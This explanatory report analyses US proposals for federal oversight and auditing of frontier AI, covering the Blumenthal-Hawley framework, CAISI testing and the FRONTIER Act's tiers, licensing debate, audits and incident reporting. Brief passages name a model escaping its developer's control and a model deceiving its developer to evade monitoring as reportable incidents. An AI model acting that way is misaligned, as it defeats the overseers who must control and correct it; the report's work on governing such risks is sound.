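# Independent federal bodies for auditing high-risk and frontier AI, and how they would work with state attorneys general

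## What has been proposed and what exists now

In September 2023 two US senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, proposed an independent federal body to oversee companies that build artificial intelligence. It would register, license and audit the companies, and it might share enforcement with the states. Congress has not created such a body. Members of both parties have since turned parts of the idea into bills, and a small office in the Commerce Department tests the leading companies' models with their consent. But as of December 2026 no federal agency has standing power to require an AI company to undergo a safety audit.

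Senator Blumenthal's office published the proposal as a single page headed "Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act". At the time, Blumenthal chaired the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. The proposal covers the oversight body in one paragraph of five sentences. Most of the questions that later drafters had to settle already appear there in some form.

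### The oversight body, clause by clause

The framework would require registration by developers of "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and by developers of models for "high-risk situations", such as facial recognition. A company that registers tells the government that it exists and what it makes. Registration alone doesn't keep anyone out of a market. Anyone can register a business name, for example, without showing that the business is any good.

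Those examples come from two quite different ways of regulating AI. One regulates general-purpose models for what they are able to do. A model that can find software flaws nobody else has noticed is dangerous whoever uses it, so the rules attach to the model itself, often once its training has passed some amount of computing. The House bills of 2026 call such a model a frontier model and set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The other approach regulates how a system is used. A facial recognition program may be tiny by comparison, and harmless when it sorts holiday photographs, but it can lead police to arrest the wrong person. A high-risk system is one that the law singles out for where people use it, whatever its size. An auditor of a frontier model would check whether the developer's safeguards hold, while an auditor of a police face-matching system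 would check how often it picks the wrong person and who reviews the match. Blumenthal and Hawley gave both jobs to one body.

The framework also calls for licensing, which is a much bigger step than registration. An activity that requires a licence, such as practising medicine, is illegal without one, and whoever grants the licence can attach conditions or revoke it. To get one, an AI company would have to give the body information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance (rules for what data goes into a model and who may handle it) and reporting adverse incidents. The senators did not specify what the licence would permit. A company might need it to train a model, to release one, or simply to stay in the AI business, and those are very different burdens.

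The body would also have authority "to conduct audits of companies seeking licenses". An audit is an examination by someone outside the part of the company under review, usually outside the company altogether, who looks at records and systems, questions staff, and reports whether the company meets some standard. Read literally, the quoted phrase covers applicants. Companies that already held a licence would presumably face audits too, since keeping it would depend on maintaining the four programmes, but the wording does not quite cover them. As far as one can tell from the page, the body's own staff would do the auditing. House members drafting their own version in 2026 gave much of that job to private auditors.

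In the same sentence, Blumenthal and Hawley call for the body to "cooperate with other enforcers, including considering vesting concurrent enforcement authority in state Attorneys General". A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer, elected in most states, who can sue companies on behalf of residents, often under state law. Concurrent enforcement would let attorneys general also sue under the federal AI statute, so a company could face a case from Texas or California even if federal officials chose not to act. Blumenthal and Hawley called only for considering this power, and the body could not have granted it alone, because letting state officials sue under the new federal law would take an act of Congress.

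The body would also monitor and report on technological developments and the economic effects of AI. The senators give employment as an example. This work would be research rather than enforcement, although much of the data would have to come from the companies.

Last, the framework calls for strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff because of concerns about capture and the revolving door. Capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to police. The revolving door is the movement of staff between regulator and industry, which is one way capture comes about. Strict rules would make it harder to hire qualified staff, since many of the people who know how to test a frontier model learned it at a company that builds one.

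### The rest of the page, and what it leaves out

The framework has four more parts, two of which involve the oversight body. The legal accountability part would let both the body and private plaintiffs hold companies accountable, and Congress would make clear that Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not apply to AI. The transparency part would have developers disclose essential facts about training data, accuracy and safety, and the body would run a public database of models and of incidents in which AI caused harm. The other two parts cover export controls against China, Russia and other adversaries, and protections for consumers and children, including a right to human review when a company uses AI to make decisions about people.

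The framework is not a bill, so Congress cannot vote on it. It has no threshold for "sophisticated", no fines, no budget, and no department to house the body. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted press reports that the framework would form the basis of a bill. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025, but it is narrower than the framework.

The framework also does not address preemption, which has since become one of the main disputes. Under preemption, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can bar states from regulating a whole subject. Congress could set a floor that every company must meet, leaving states free to require more, or a ceiling that states may not exceed. California, New York and Illinois already have safety laws for frontier models, so the choice would affect those states immediately. When House members proposed in June 2026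 to displace state rules on the development of AI models for three years, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that they were building a "federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*.

A federal law can preempt a state's own rules and still let the state go to court to enforce the federal ones, which is called concurrent enforcement. The June 2026 proposal was meant to work that way. According to a document from one sponsor's office, quoted by Roll Call, state attorneys general would enforce the new federal standards after the states' own frontier laws were preempted.

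### What the federal government can do now

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the closest thing to an oversight body today. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and was called the AI Safety Institute under the Biden administration. It tests models by agreement with the companies that make them. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026.

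CAISI has better access than one might expect from a voluntary scheme. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the office had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that had not been released. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see the model's underlying capabilities, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. But testing a model is narrower than auditing a company. A test can show that a model helps with a cyberattack, but not whether the developer follows its own safety procedures or whether managers overruled the safety staff. Companies are also not legally required to sign an agreement.

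On 2 June 2026 President Trump added a second voluntary channel through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under section 3, agencies first develop a classified process for measuring AI models' ability at cyber operations, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". This tests capability in one field and is unrelated to the computing threshold in the House bills. The agencies then design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". That release may come well before the public gets the model, though press accounts often describe the period simply as a 30-day review before release.

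The order also rules out the central mechanism of the Blumenthal-Hawley framework. It provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

It is harder to establish how the review works in practice, because the administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. People who attended briefings told Axios, in *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), that it applies only to closed models (those whose developers keep the underlying files to themselves) and doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. They said that during the 30 days, companies would restrict which employees could reach the model and log who did. A mix of officials would conduct the review, with no single office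 in charge. The text was still secret in mid-October, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not determine which models were covered.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, goes further and argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme is voluntary in name only. Conner cites the events that followed the order. On 12 June, ten days after it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Conner infers that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic.

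That inference is plausible, though it rests on two companies in one month. Just Security, an online law journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have used the order to create a licensing scheme without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. Both can be true, because the administration has leverage over when a model comes out through export law, but it has no general licensing power. The June episodes did not involve any inspection of how a company manages risk. Even on Conner's account, then, the government can delay a release without having the power to order an audit.

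On 29 September 2026, Trump published "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it. The companies committed to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Trump called the deal "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

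Deadlines followed in December. Each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that misses a deadline will have broken its word to the President, but the accord gives no regulator or attorney general grounds to sue.

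### The bills and where they stand

Six efforts in Congress bear on the idea of an oversight body. In date order:

- In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which would make developers of advanced AI take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy.
- In early June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act draft, a 269-page text for discussion that joins audits of frontier developers to preemption and workforce measures.
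- On 23 July 2026 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a stand-alone bill on frontier developers which, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported, grew out of the June draft.
- In September 2026 senators were negotiating a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
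- On 19 November 2026 Trahan proposed changes to the FRONTIER Act, the November revisions.
- The SAFE AI Act is an outline and not yet a bill.

None of these proposals is law. The FRONTIER Act is the most developed, since it is a formal bill with detailed text. It has five original cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It covers only the half of the 2023 idea that concerns powerful models, and leaves out facial recognition and other high-risk systems. The House has been slow to act on AI bills of every kind. Eleven cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

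The Senate did no better. In mid-September, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill of theirs (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Two weeks later the wider talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Around the same time, a Republican objection blocked a separate AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technology had "rendered obsolete" the House's earlier report on AI legislation, and that consensus was elusive.

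The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. If S. 2938 and H.R. 9925 lapse, sponsors would have to reintroduce them under new numbers, and committees would start over. Trahan proposed the November revisions after the election, with only weeks of the session left, so they probably matter more as a starting text for the next Congress than as amendments in this one.

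Control of Congress also changes in January. The majority party in each chamber picks the committee chairs and largely decides which bills come to a vote, so new leaders could advance a bill that the current Republican leaders have not acted on, or rewrite its terms on state law before advancing it. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that President Trump "remains opposed to regulation". Unless his view changes, a law creating an oversight body would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to survive a veto.

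## Which companies would be covered, and whether they would need a licence

The Blumenthal-Hawley framework covered both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, but the leading bills of 2026 cover only general-purpose models. Most of these bills also require less of a company before it releases a model than the framework's proposed licence would have.

### Coverage by use and by capability

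A rule based on use needs a list of covered settings, such as police identification, hiring and credit, and borderline uses are hard to classify. For example, if software ranks job applications for a recruiter who then chooses whom to interview, it is unclear whether the ranking counts as a hiring decision. If an employer uses a general-purpose chatbot for the ranking, the drafter also has to decide whether the duties fall on the employer or on the chatbot's developer, who may not know about that use.

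A rule based on capability needs no list, but nobody can measure what a model can do before it exists. Drafters therefore use stand-ins such as the amount of computing used in training and the developer's revenue and spending. Companies already have these numbers, but they may not reflect how dangerous a model is.

The FRONTIER Act and the bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025 both rely only on the stand-ins. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the 2025 bill's computing threshold is high enough to leave out routine commercial AI. Neither bill would cover AI used for facial recognition, hiring or credit. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the FRONTIER Act would preserve state rules on how people deploy and use AI, so a company that sells face matching to the police would mostly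 be subject to state law.

### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. All three cover only companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A company's revenue and spending determine its tier, and each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it. The figures here come from the bill as introduced in July.

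| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No test | No test | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly compliance audit; register |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed private auditor to judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

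A company has to meet both financial thresholds to move up a tier. On the first day of every month, it recalculates its totals for the previous 36 months, so the $1 billion threshold works out to about $333 million a year and the $50 million threshold to less than $17 million a year. AI spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, however the company's accounts treat them. A developer therefore couldn't stay under the threshold by spreading the cost of a training run over several years in its accounts.

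Revenue and spending also include those of affiliates, which is meant to stop a rich parent company from putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. But the definition of an affiliate covers only control "through an intermediary", so read literally it might exclude a parent that owns the laboratory directly. This looks like a drafting mistake that a few words would fix.

### A worked example

Engineers estimate the computing in a training run with a rule of thumb:

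training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words in its training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The model uses about two of them, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction, and the training program uses about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

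Training a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) on 20 trillion tokens of text (2 × 10^13) takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is 20% over the threshold of 10^26.

Many models send each token through only part of the network, and the formula counts only the parameters in use. If our trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, training would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold. The bill also counts later work on the model, so a developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations in the first training run and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) would exceed the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

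Now suppose that three invented companies each train the 1.2 × 10^26 model.

- **Alder** has spent $2 billion of its investors' money on AI over the 36 months and earned $40 million. Its spending is double the figure for the large tier, but its revenue is too low, so it stays in the bottom tier. It must publish a report when it releases the model and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. It doesn't need a safety framework, an auditor or a registration.
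- **Birch** has spent $3 billion and earned $600 million. It is a large frontier developer and owes all three.
- **Cedar** has spent $15 billion and earned $20 billion. It is a very large frontier developer, and on top of Birch's duties it must let a licensed private auditor judge its safeguards continuously.

A fourth company, Dogwood, sells facial recognition to police departments and earned $300 million over the same period. Its model has 100 million parameters. Even if its training images amounted to a trillion tokens, the formula would give 6 × 10^20 operations, and the threshold is about 170,000 times higher. Dogwood wouldn't be covered however much computing it used or however often its model misidentified people, because a frontier model must first be a foundation model, meaning one that learned from broad data, produces general output and can adapt to many different tasks. Dogwood's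 model only recognises faces.

Alder is the difficult case, with $2 billion of spending but only $40 million of revenue. A revenue test makes sense if the worry is harm to customers, because a company with few sales has few customers. But the catastrophic risks in the bill include a model escaping its developer's control, which could happen at a laboratory with no customers. The bill seems to reflect this, since it requires large developers to report on risks from models used only inside the company. On that reasoning, Alder's spending is a better guide for a regulator than its revenue.

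The Great American AI Act draft of June would not have covered Alder at all. Its $50 million revenue test applied even to the basic category of frontier developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill puts such a company in the bottom tier. Dropping the revenue test from the large tier as well would move the company into that tier.

### Thresholds that can rise but not fall

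The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending by regulation. At least every two years, this official would have to decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons. Only Congress could lower the thresholds.

This seems inconsistent with the bill's own instructions, which require the Under Secretary to choose thresholds that cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, allowing for advances in both hardware and algorithms. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise the threshold, because more companies can then afford 10^26 operations, including companies whose models are by then unremarkable. But better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers can get the same ability from less computing.

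If the computing needed for a given level of ability halved every year, then in two years a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations using only 2.5 × 10^25, a quarter of the threshold. The Under Secretary might know that such models were dangerous and still have no power to cover them.

The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for AI safety laws, had warned about this in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023). It wanted the oversight body to adjust its thresholds as training became more efficient. It pointed to "effective compute", a measure in Anthropic's safety policy that adjusts the raw count of operations to account for better algorithms.

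By contrast, the 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of the models covered, according to Biometric Update, but the definition would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. That process is slow, but the Secretary could at least ask Congress for a change. The FRONTIER Act's one-way rule is presumably meant to assure smaller companies that no future regulator will extend the law to them, and they have some reason to want that assurance. But under that rule, the threshold may miss more and more of the models it was meant to cover.

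### Licence, registration or neither

A law can cover a company without requiring it to get a licence or even register. Such a company can release a model without contacting the government first, though it may still have to publish information, or be held responsible for harm later.

The FRONTIER Act would require large frontier developers to register rather than obtain a licence. Under section 4(k), a large frontier developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement and payment of a fee. But the bill gives the Under Secretary no grounds for refusing a complete statement, and the statement contains nothing about whether the model is safe. It lists the company's names and addresses, three contacts, and its owners. A private company must name everyone who holds 5% or more, or held that much in the past five years. For a public company the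 threshold is 50%, so most would have no one to name.

The company renews the statement every year, or sooner if details change, such as the owner of a frontier model. Its fee covers the cost of running the register, and the Under Secretary publishes a list of the companies that have filed. A large developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million over a full year, which is not much for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years.

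Registration would produce a directory with ownership records, which would still help a federal official or state attorney general investigating an incident. They would know whom to call and could see whether a foreign investor owned a tenth of the company. New York and Illinois already have similar filing duties. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft lacked them. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, calls the FRONTIER Act "still a visibility bill at heart", which seems right for the registration rule.

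A company like Alder does not need government approval before a release. It must publish its report by the time of the release, but nobody in government has to read it first.

The 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal bill would not require a licence, but a developer would have to take part in the Energy Department's testing programme and hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. If it refused, releasing the model would be illegal, and Biometric Update notes that this includes open-source release. This requirement is easier to meet than a safety standard, but it is stricter and much more intrusive than registration.

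Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, revived the idea of a full licence on 3 December 2026, when he introduced the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a licensing regime in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. The paper compares it with a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, under which government evaluators would test models and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

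Requiring approval for a model and having the power to block it lead to different results when the regulator does nothing. If a company needs approval, its model stays off the market until the regulator answers, but if the regulator has to step in to block a release, the model can come out because the office was too busy to act. For a new agency short of people who can test frontier models, this difference could matter as much as the standard it applies. The FRONTIER Act takes the more permissive approach. Its Commerce Secretary could stop a model by emergency order, but a developer wouldn't have to wait for a decision before release.

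### The case for a licence

In 2023, licensing had support from the AI industry as well as from its critics. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Blumenthal's subcommittee that a new agency should license AI efforts above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. Microsoft published a plan the same month that included licences for highly capable models. The Center for AI Policy recorded that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the Blumenthal-Hawley framework "a strong and positive step" when it appeared.

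The main argument for requiring a licence is that fines and lawsuits come after the harm, which is too late for a harm on the scale of a pandemic. The Center for AI Policy argued that models were already gaining dangerous abilities, and that the leading companies struggled to predict when the next ones would appear. If a developer can't predict what its model will be able to do, there is a case for having someone else check it before release.

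A licence requirement also shifts the burden of proof from the government to the company. Without it, the government must show that a model is dangerous, using evidence held mostly by the company. An applicant for a licence has to produce that evidence itself. The Center wanted the licensing body to examine the technical safeguards and their limits, the protection of the model's files against theft, and the developer's tests for abilities such as writing malware or designing biological weapons.

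The Center proposed a fast-track exemption for models that clearly posed no catastrophic risk, such as those used for self-driving vehicles and fraud detection. The FRONTIER Act makes such an exemption largely unnecessary because these specialised models are not foundation models.

### Objections and replies

The most common objection to licences is that they keep newcomers out. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers, testing and months of delay over billions in sales, while a start-up may run out of money waiting. This is also why some people distrusted the companies that asked for licensing in 2023, because those companies would have been among the first to get licences, and the requirement would then have made it harder for others to compete with them.

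In October 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to a draft bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, that would treat any model above 10^25 operations as a frontier model. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduced his post.

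Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argued that tying coverage to heavy spending on AI research and development spares start-ups (Office of Representative Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). This is true of audits and registration, which begin at $1 billion of spending, but not quite true of the bottom tier, which has no spending test.

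If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, before salaries and failed experiments. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which plenty of well-funded start-ups could pay. So Sacks has a point about the lower threshold, and his objection will get stronger as chips get cheaper. At 10^26, the objection is weak for now because the FRONTIER Act places only light duties on the bottom tier. It would be stronger against a full licence at the same threshold, because a company can write a report much faster than it can get a government decision.

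Developers of open-weight models publish the files that make up the model, so anyone can download, run and alter it. A licensing body can revoke a company's licence, but it can't recall the copies. Supporters of licensing see this as the best reason to check models before release. Opponents answer that a developer can't guarantee how others will use a model that anyone can retrain, so a strict licence would amount to a ban on publishing. It would also do little about a foreign laboratory with no business in the United States that posts its files online.

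I think the supporters are right that a check should come before publication, since a later one would be too late to contain anything. But their argument applies only to models dangerous enough to justify holding back, and the foreign releases that opponents point to limit how much an American licence could achieve alone. The FRONTIER Act takes a much milder approach. It gives the release of a model's weights as an example of a change that may require a new risk assessment, and a developer that makes such a change must publish a new report.

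A licensing body may also have no agreed test to apply, for example to a model that might help someone make a weapon. Under the FRONTIER Act, private auditors would judge safeguards adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The bill contains no method for quantifying either, so two competent auditors could easily disagree.

The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed what licensing is like without a published test. A bipartisan group in the House wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to ask what legal authority the controls rested on and what the criteria were for approving licences, according to the Office of Representative Liccardo. In August five Democratic senators asked the administration similar questions. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asks what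 public process and standards decide when a model is risky enough to restrict, and the Office of Senator Warner (2026) complained of "opaque standards". Companies can't prepare for a test they haven't seen, and they have no good way to show that an official applied it unfairly.

Schiff signed the August letter and introduced the licensing bill four months later, and the two are more compatible than they might seem. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If officials are going to hold up releases anyway, a statute can at least require them to publish their criteria and give reasons. The Center for AI Policy gave another reply in 2023: useful practices such as risk assessments and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) already existed, and a licence could require them even without a perfect pass mark.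 The four programmes that Blumenthal and Hawley wanted from licence holders follow the same logic, but a company can run all four and still release a dangerous model.

The last objection is that computing power is a poor measure of danger. A specialised biology model might need a small fraction of 10^26 operations and still help someone design a pathogen, while a huge general model might be harmless because its safeguards work. The Center for AI Policy, which argued for licences, accepted part of this objection and wanted the count adjusted for what a model could do. The usual defence of counting operations is that a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts, but can't test a model's abilities until there is a model to test.

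That seems a fair defence of using computing as a trigger for a closer look, but computing is a much poorer basis for refusing permission. If the threshold catches a harmless model under the FRONTIER Act, the developer writes an unnecessary report, whereas under a licensing law the public may wait months for the model. A legislature that wants to require licences therefore needs a better measure than one that only wants a register.

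### What the supporters of 2023 want now

OpenAI has moved towards supporting rules that don't require a licence. Khan (2026) explains in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the company's June blueprint proposes a "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois rely on published safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. Illinois also requires outside audits, but none of the three states requires a licence to release a model.

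Altman was also unenthusiastic when the government tried something close to a licence. After it asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few partners, he announced this as "bad news" and said the company was working to reach general availability as fast as it could, according to the Center for American Progress. He was complaining about one delay under unpublished rules, so this doesn't prove that he would oppose a licence with clear criteria. In December Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for standards to keep people "in control of the future", according to Hashim and colleagues, but standards could come with or without a licence.

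Microsoft has also left open whether companies would need a licence. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, as writing in December that governments would need to "define the safe frontier for AI development in law" in 2027. Both a licensing law and a reporting law would need such a definition.

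## How an audit of a frontier developer would work

Suppose an AI company has promised, in its published safety framework, to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A compliance audit would establish whether the company ran the tests. An adequacy assessment would judge whether those tests could detect a dangerous model, and whether the company's safeguards would hold if a model were dangerous. Government scientists could also run their own tests on the model.

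The FRONTIER Act would have private auditors conduct the compliance audits and adequacy assessments. The bill Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025 relies on government testing.

### Checking a company against its own framework

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large frontier developer's framework would have to explain how the company decides that a model might be dangerous, decides whether to release the model or use it internally, and protects the model's files from theft. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements by regulation. A company that made a significant change to its framework would have 30 days to publish its reasons.

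Every year the company would hire an outside auditor. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires the auditor to report whether the company has "substantially complied" with its framework and to describe any material deviation and the reason for it. The auditor would also examine internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have the power to carry it out.

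A recent lapse at Anthropic shows what such an audit might catch. The company uses filters, called classifiers, meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It first deployed models with these filters in May 2025, but did not run them on its contractors' conversations until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If a framework promises filters on all traffic, an auditor can find a gap like this by comparing the promise with the system's logs, without knowing any biology. A yearly audit might still find it late, because a gap that opens just after one audit can last until the next.

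The bigger weakness is that a company can pass by promising very little. A commitment to test for biological risks "where appropriate" is almost impossible to violate. Each specific commitment adds a violation the auditor could find. The federal minimum requirements would limit this problem. A framework must also explain how the company uses a third party to assess whether its models will exceed its risk thresholds and how well its safeguards work. But for a company like Birch, the invented developer in the large tier, the bill itself sets no standard for that review and doesn't require a licensed auditor to do it.

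### The assessment cycle

Very large frontier developers would also need an independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor that the government licenses to make adequacy assessments. The IVO would assess the company continuously and report at least every six months, or more often if it thought the risks warranted it. It would cover models the company uses only internally as well as those it releases.

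Each report goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. It has to describe the methods, any limits on what the IVO could examine, any failures it found and the corrections it recommends. The lead assessor signs a statement that the report is accurate and leaves out nothing material.

The timeline below applies the bill to Cedar, the invented company in the top tier. It assumes that the law is fully in force by 2029 and that everyone uses all the time allowed.

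| Date | Event | Time limit in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2029 | Cedar receives its compliance audit, which found that one team had run a model without monitoring for three weeks | One audit a year |
| 9 February | Cedar publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit | 30 days after receiving it |
| 1 March | The IVO reports that a simple trick gets past Cedar's biology filters, and recommends better ones | At least every six months |
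| 15 March | Cedar tells the IVO what it has done or intends to do | 14 days after receiving the report |
| 22 March | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough | 7 days after Cedar's reply |
| 31 March | Cedar sends the Under Secretary its own report, with the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the assessment | 30 days after receiving the assessment |
| 10 May | After an update to the model, the IVO concludes that the new filters are no longer adequate | None |
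| 17 May | The IVO sends a supplemental report to Cedar and the Under Secretary | 7 days after reaching its conclusion |
| 24 May | Cedar replies to the IVO | 7 days |
| 31 May | The IVO gives a new opinion | 7 days |
| 7 June | Cedar sends its response and the opinion to the Under Secretary | 21 days after receiving the supplemental report |
| 20 June, 9 a.m. | Cedar's staff find convincing evidence that an intruder copied the model's files | None |
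| 23 June, 9 a.m. | Cedar reports the theft to the Under Secretary | 72 hours |
| 25 June | The Under Secretary orders an extra assessment | At any time |
| 1 September | The IVO's next regular report is due | Six months after the last |

The Under Secretary learns about the weak filters on 1 March, when Cedar does, but might not see Cedar's plan for another 30 days. The model can stay on the market in the meantime. Cedar must describe its corrections without misrepresenting them, but this cycle has no deadline for finishing them. If the IVO decides that the failure poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who can issue an emergency order.

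The audit cycle is also not tied to model releases. Cedar could launch a new model in April with only the public report that every frontier developer must publish, and the IVO might not report on the model until September. The IVO would have to act sooner if it concluded that its earlier finding no longer held, but the seven-day deadline starts only when it reaches that conclusion. An IVO that monitored Cedar's systems daily would probably notice the problem much sooner than one that visited twice a year.

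The bill calls the extra assessment ordered on 25 June an ad hoc assessment. The Under Secretary can order one to reproduce an earlier finding, to check that a company has made its corrections, or to examine a significant change in risk, for example after an incident. The bill sets no deadline for completing one.

### Reporting incidents

The critical safety incidents that every frontier developer would have to report are of four kinds:

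- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk (deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count)

The company must report an incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The 72-hour rule applies "except as provided" in the 24-hour rule, so it is unclear whether the company must also report these urgent incidents to the Under Secretary. It would be odd if it didn't have to, because the Under Secretary would then receive reports of only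 the less urgent incidents.

Incident reports are confidential. The Under Secretary must review every one that a developer submits and, from 2028, send Congress a yearly report with anonymised totals. Members of the public, including a company's own employees, can report incidents through the same channel. Large developers also submit a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

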